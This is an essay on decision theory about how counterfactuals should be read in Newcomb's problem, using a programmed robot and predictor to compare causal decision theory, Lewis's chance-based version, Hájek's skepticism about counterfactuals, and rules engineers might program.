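Suppose the predictor reads only dispositions and has filled the box. One complaint about the sentence is that the robot couldn't have taken both boxes. This is right if "this reliable one-boxer" refers to the robot's total disposition, which allows no exceptions. On the orthodox view, which Timothy Williamson defends in *Counterpossibles*, counterfactuals with impossible if-clauses are all true, or at least not false, so they don't help anyone choose. But a disposition in the everyday sense allows exceptions, and a ray could have struck this robot and made it take both boxes. The complaint then applies only to stricter suppositions, such as that the same program gave a different output.

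The sentence also doesn't specify what made the robot take both boxes. A ray that hit the wiring to its arm just before the choice would have come too late to affect the forecast. If a ray had altered the stored program a week earlier, the predictor would have examined a two-boxer and left the box empty.

How we read a counterfactual also depends on context, as it did with Jim and Jack. Gallow notes that when a player has taken both boxes against a perfect predictor, many people can hear it as true that if she had taken only one, she would have won $1,000,000, and can also hear it as true that she would have won nothing.

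The remaining complaint is that if the world is indeterministic, there may be only a probability of each result that could have followed the act. This hardly matters for money already in a box, though quantum mechanics leaves a minute chance that even a stack of banknotes would have disappeared. It matters more if a random device fills the box after the choice and the robot's movements can disturb the device.

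### How much must be definite?

The founders of CDT made different assumptions about how much is definite when an agent supposes an act. Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper's formula uses the probability that each outcome *would* follow the act, so it requires every act to have one outcome that would definitely follow, even if the agent doesn't know which.

Gallow shows that the formula can permit a sure loss if there is no fact about what would have happened. Suppose someone charges $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads, so a buyer is sure to lose either $99 or $100. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true, and a buyer who knows this gives each a probability of zero. The formula multiplies both losses by zero, so it values the bet at $0 and permits her to buy it.

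The same thing could happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the robot is certain that it will take one box and find the million, and that there is no fact about what it would find if it took both. The formula then assigns a value of $1,000,000 to one-boxing and $0 to two-boxing. It recommends one-boxing only because it gives no weight to any result of two-boxing.

Lewis rejected definite outcomes and assumed only definite chances. In his version, the agent considers hypotheses about how the chances of various results depend on what she does. If K is such a hypothesis and V measures value, then

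U(a) = Σ P(K) × V(a and K)

The buyer is sure that the coin would have a 50% chance of landing heads, so the bet is worth 0.5 × (−$99) + 0.5 × (−$100) = −$99.50, and she turns it down. Skyrms reached the same conclusion by defining the probability of a counterfactual as the chance that the agent expects the result to have, given her act and the factors beyond her influence.

A causal theorist who accepts this version doesn't need a fact about what the box would have contained. Suppose a random device fills the box just after the choice, with a 99% chance of putting in $1,000,000, and any change in the robot's movements would disturb the draw without changing the odds. There may be no fact about whether the box would have been full if the robot had taken both boxes. Two-boxing still has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000, compared with $990,000 for one-boxing.

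Sometimes even the chances seem indefinite. James Joyce thinks there is no definite chance that an extra child, whom a person never actually has, would grow up to be a dentist. Joyce and Jordan Howard Sobel therefore use a more general method, which spreads the probability of each possible world over worlds in which the agent performs the act. When the chances are indefinite, Joyce only sets limits on the result. The probability of C on the supposition of an act is at least the expected chance of C and at most one minus the expected chance of not-C. Cases with no definite chance add nothing to either expectation.

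Suppose an agent is 60% sure that the box would certainly be full if she took both, and thinks that otherwise there is no definite chance that it would be. Joyce's limits allow any probability from 0.6 to 1 that it would be full, so two-boxing could be worth anything from $601,000 to $1,001,000. If one-boxing is worth $1,000,000, two-boxing is better across the whole range allowed by the limits only if she is more than 99.9% sure that the box would be full. A causal theorist would say that she should be sure of this if she knows that the money is already there.

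Brian Hedden, whose 2023 paper Gallow discusses, rejects Lewis's middle position. Hedden is attracted to the view that there is a definite fact about what would have happened, but he thinks that anyone who doubts this should also doubt that there are always precise chances. He calls his view counterfactual decision theory and argues that it is better than CDT. In one example, a woman wants a window broken, and someone else's rock is already on its way. If she throws her own rock, it will deflect the first one and break the window. Her throw would cause the breakage, but the window would break without it, so throwing wastes energy.

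Hedden accepts that existing versions of CDT also advise against throwing, but he thinks this advice conflicts with their guiding idea, that an act is good if it is likely to cause good results. Gallow replies that the guiding idea was always about influence. The woman can cause the window to break but has no influence over whether it breaks. Gallow concludes that counterfactual decision theory is the most popular version of CDT, not a rival to it. The disagreement about chances remains, but Gallow points out that Lewis had misgivings about them too.

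### Are most counterfactuals false?

Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, goes much further than Joyce's doubts about dentists. He discusses Stalnaker's story in which someone runs off with a coin before anyone can toss it. Tweedledee insists it would have landed heads, and Tweedledum insists it would have landed tails. Stalnaker thinks neither is right, because no fact settles the question. Hájek thinks both are wrong, because saying how the coin would have landed denies that the toss would have been a matter of chance.

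Hájek argues that no chance below one is high enough to establish what *would* happen. His example is a biased coin, but the argument also applies to the robot. In each game, its chance of taking one box is 0.999999999. Suppose that is enough to say that it *would* take one box. Then if it played 100 billion games, it would take one box in the first, in the second, and so on, and therefore in all of them. But the chance of that is about 4 in 10⁴⁴, so by the same standard it would *not* take one box in all of them, which is a contradiction.

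Most everyday counterfactuals are false, because quantum mechanics gives almost any event some chance of not happening as expected. "If someone dropped a cup, it would fall" is false because the cup might not fall. Hájek allows that such sentences can still be appropriate to say. The sentence about the opaque box is also false by this standard, because the banknotes might have disappeared, but this is no more of a problem for it than for the sentence about the cup.

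Determinism wouldn't solve the problem with these counterfactuals. *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (Hájek 2024) gives the example of a person who helps an old lady across the street when he could have gone to the pub. "If he had gone to the pub" doesn't specify the millisecond at which he would have arrived, and small differences in timing can affect which children are later conceived. The if-clause could specify the millisecond, but nobody can choose to arrive at a particular one. Hájek calls this the problem of clumsiness. The more precisely we describe an act, the less able a person is to choose it. The difficulty is worse for the robot, because it can't decide to be struck by a ray at all.

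In that paper, Hájek criticizes the moral theory that the right act is the one that would have the best consequences. Suppose a psychopath is thinking of connecting a doomsday device to a fair coin. It isn't true that billions of people would die if he did, since the coin might land safely, so a theory based only on what *would* happen leaves out most of what is wrong with the act. The earliest version of CDT has the same gap, as the $100 bet shows. Lewis's version is less vulnerable, and Hájek allows that the circumstances of an imaginary toss may determine the chance of heads.

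Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, answers Hájek by proposing basic facts about what would have happened, which make ordinary counterfactuals true. On this view, the stolen coin would have landed one particular way, though nobody could find out which. Hájek finds such facts mysterious and argues that if they determined the outcome of the toss, it wouldn't be a matter of chance. The dispute may not matter to someone making a choice. A buyer who believes in these facts but can't know them will think heads and tails equally likely, and will value the $100 bet at −$99.50, as Lewis does.

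In *Unspecific antecedents*, Schwarz replies to the argument from imprecision. Suppose Bob takes a medicine that reacts badly with alcohol. "If Bob had wine, he would have a reaction" seems true until someone mentions alcohol-free wine. Hájek would say that the sentence was false all along. Schwarz thinks it may still be true, but misleading once alcohol-free wine is under discussion, because it then suggests that Bob would react to that too. Similarly, "the box would have been full" might be true of the robot even though one kind of ray, a week earlier, would have led the predictor to leave the box empty. Schwarz says that this reply doesn't answer the argument from chance.

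Schwarz also repeats an example from Jonathan Bennett that is awkward for causal theorists. On the morning of 15 August 1941, the German army was far from Moscow. If we keep the past the same for as long as possible, the army could have reached Moscow that day only through an extremely unlikely quantum event that moved it there. But when someone says "if the German army had reached Moscow on 15 August", we imagine an earlier and less dramatic change, not soldiers baffled about how they got there. For the robot, the earlier and more ordinary change is a different program, rather than a late and freakish ray. If speakers treat the robot as they treat the army, they will say that the opaque box would have been empty.

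### Specifying the disruption

Most of the complaints disappear if we replace the sentence with a fuller one: "If a ray had struck the wiring to this robot's arm after the predictor had read its program and filled the box, and the arm had therefore taken both boxes, the opaque box would have been full."

| Complaint | Original sentence | Fuller sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The robot couldn't have taken both boxes | Applies if we hold its total disposition fixed | No longer applies if a ray could have struck |
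| The cause of the act is missing | Applies | No longer applies |
| Context selects different readings | Applies | Hardly applies, since the predictor read the unaltered program |
| There is only a chance of each result | Applies | Applies, but the chance that the money would have vanished is negligible |

If the world is deterministic and no ray is on its way, we still have to imagine a miracle or a different past. If the predictor can foresee rays, we must also explain why she missed this one. Once we specify these details, only Hájek's argument from chance remains, and we can avoid it by saying that the box would almost certainly have been full.

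However, the fuller sentence is about an accident, and a robot choosing between one box and two isn't choosing whether to have an accident. *Why would you do that?* proposes that when we suppose someone acts after rational deliberation, we should presuppose that her reasons still motivate her, and ignore possibilities in which she suddenly becomes confused. This way of specifying the act excludes the ray, so the robot must have reasoned its way to taking both boxes. But we still have to say whether its reasoning began to differ before or after the predictor read the program, because that determines what is in the box.

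### Do the causal facts settle it?

Gallow answers that the relevant counterfactuals are causal, which means they hold fixed everything except the choice and whatever the choice influences. The robot's choice doesn't influence the forecast, so the box would have been full. This answer selects one reading of the counterfactual and explains why an agent should care about that reading, since it shows what is under her control. It also avoids deciding which possible worlds are most similar to ours. Hájek argues in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* that both "most" and "similar" have structural problems.

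The weakness of the answer is that we must already know what the choice influences. Gallow says that if he came to believe that the laws of nature vary with our choices, in the causal sense, he would conclude that our choices influence the laws. So we can't use the definition to decide which of the two to believe. A functional theorist can also accept the definition and say that the output of the robot's program influences the forecast through the predictor's copy.

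Lewis and Joyce also analysed influence in terms of counterfactuals, which makes it hard for them to use influence to explain counterfactuals. They may not have needed to, since, according to Gallow, they wanted causal theorists with different accounts of influence to be able to share one theory of choice.

### Are they like probabilities?

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski compares counterfactuals to degrees of belief. Probability theory requires the probabilities of rain and no rain to add up to one, but it doesn't determine how likely rain is. People made progress on probability theory by setting aside the question of which beliefs are objectively correct. Demski suggests doing the same for counterfactuals by allowing agents to have many different ones and looking for the rules that separate coherent sets from incoherent ones.

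The main rule of a very permissive version is that if an agent holds that A would be true if it did B, and it does B, then A must be true. Experience can therefore refute only counterfactuals about acts the agent performs. A robot that expects only $1,000 from two-boxing will take one box and never test that belief.

This freedom is useful in a puzzle called Troll Bridge. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying put, but if it crosses because its logic is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. An agent whose choices follow its proofs can prove that crossing would lead to the explosion, by an argument like the one about the $5 and $10 bills, so it stays put. If the agent's counterfactual expectations don't have to follow its proofs, it can still expect 10 from crossing. The proof then fails, because it relied on the assumption that an agent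 with such a proof wouldn't cross. The agent crosses safely and gets the 10 it expected.

Demski thinks the permissive version is too weak, because of the argument about bets, and wants counterfactual expectations to approach conditional ones as the agent learns. But for an act that only a ray would produce, this requirement brings back the cosmic ray problem. The robot can't learn from the conditional expectations what it would get by *deciding* to take both boxes, which is the question that makes people look for counterfactuals.

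### Can anyone explain them without using them?

Another view is that every explanation of counterfactuals already relies on them. Unless possible worlds are as real as ours, counterfactuals must be at least partly a human construction. If they are an unavoidable part of how people think, we can describe them only by using them. If they are a tool that people could have done without, we have to justify it by imagining how well people would do with it, and with other tools, in various circumstances, which uses counterfactuals twice. The robot's engineers face the same problem when they decide whether to program it with causal or logical counterfactuals, because they ask how much it would win with each.

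Critics reply that a machine can work out what follows from an input without information about whether the input is real. A chess program evaluates thousands of moves it won't make, and it doesn't need a theory of counterfactuals to do so. This is a good reply as long as someone has already specified what changes with the input and what stays the same. The rules of chess specify this, but people disagree about it in the robot's case.

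The circularity may also be harmless. People use logic when they defend logic, and they can still tell a valid argument from an invalid one. If counterfactuals are circular in this way, nobody can justify them to someone who has no grasp of them at all, but there may still be an answer about the opaque box, and some answers may still be better than others.

### Could decision problems do without them?

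One participant in the discussion of *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* compared Newcomb's problem to dividing by zero. The participant argued that if a decision theory gives bad results when the predictor is impossible, the fault may lie with the problem, since probabilities shouldn't be conditional on impossible propositions. A similar but less drastic proposal is to keep the problem but remove the counterfactuals from its description.

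We can often replace the counterfactual with a description of what the predictor does. In the version with transparent boxes, the predictor fills the box if the robot *would* leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. We can say instead that the predictor runs a copy of the program, gives it a picture of a full box, and puts in the million if the output is "one box". Anyone can check whether that happened. The post *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* also recommends looking more closely at what predictors do.

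*Dispositions and the Counterfactual Fallacy* (Chappell 2006) gives another reason for the change. Salt placed in water could, by coincidence, fail to dissolve. It would still be soluble, although "it would dissolve in this water" would be false. Chappell concludes that we should be wary of using counterfactuals to analyse things that don't depend on such accidents. A problem that specifies the robot's disposition and the predictor's method stays the same whether or not a ray is about to strike.

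Another participant defended the original problem by comparing it to a unit test, a small artificial check that programmers use to find errors in software. A theory that fails the test may also go wrong, less obviously, in realistic cases. More importantly, a description without counterfactuals isn't enough for the robot to decide what to do. The table of payoffs in Newcomb's problem contains no "would", and people have still argued about the problem for decades. To choose, the robot has to compare an act it will perform with one it won't. It could use conditional probabilities, as EDT does, but then the cosmic ray problem returns.

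### A definite rule for an indefinite sentence

A theory of choice can use counterfactuals even if philosophers disagree about what the English sentences mean. "Tall" is vague, but a fairground can still require riders to be at least 140 centimetres tall. Similarly, Skyrms and the statisticians who use Pearl's graphs make counterfactuals precise by stipulating what to hold fixed. Gallow describes such counterfactuals as "disciplined regimentations" of the ordinary ones.

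The engineers could program any of these rules for evaluating an act, in a game where the predictor reads the program and the chance e of a ray is known:

| Rule | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Set the act and keep the forecast that the predictor made for a one-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Set the disposition, let the forecast follow it, and let rays strike at their usual rate | $1,000,000 + $1,000e | $1,000 − $1,000e |
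| Set the act and assume that a ray caused any departure from the robot's program | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

Each rule gives a definite number, whether or not there is a fact about what would have happened. The top and bottom rules give the same values here, but their values would differ if a ray also caused damage that cost money to repair, because only the bottom rule counts the repair costs. A rule that sets the program's output gives the same values as the middle rule in this game.

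This limits what arguments about language can achieve. If English speakers nearly always backtracked when talking about reliable agents, a causal theorist could drop the word "would" and state the top rule directly. If they never backtracked, a one-boxer could do the same with the middle rule. Sandgren and Williamson make a similar distinction when they argue that deterministic cases leave the counterfactual model of deliberation intact but require us to separate the counterfactuals relevant to a choice from the rest.

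A rule can be definite and still be useless, like one that values each act by the number of letters in its name. The engineers also can't choose between the rules simply by asking which would win the most money, because the answer depends on whether they ask before or after the predictor reads the program.
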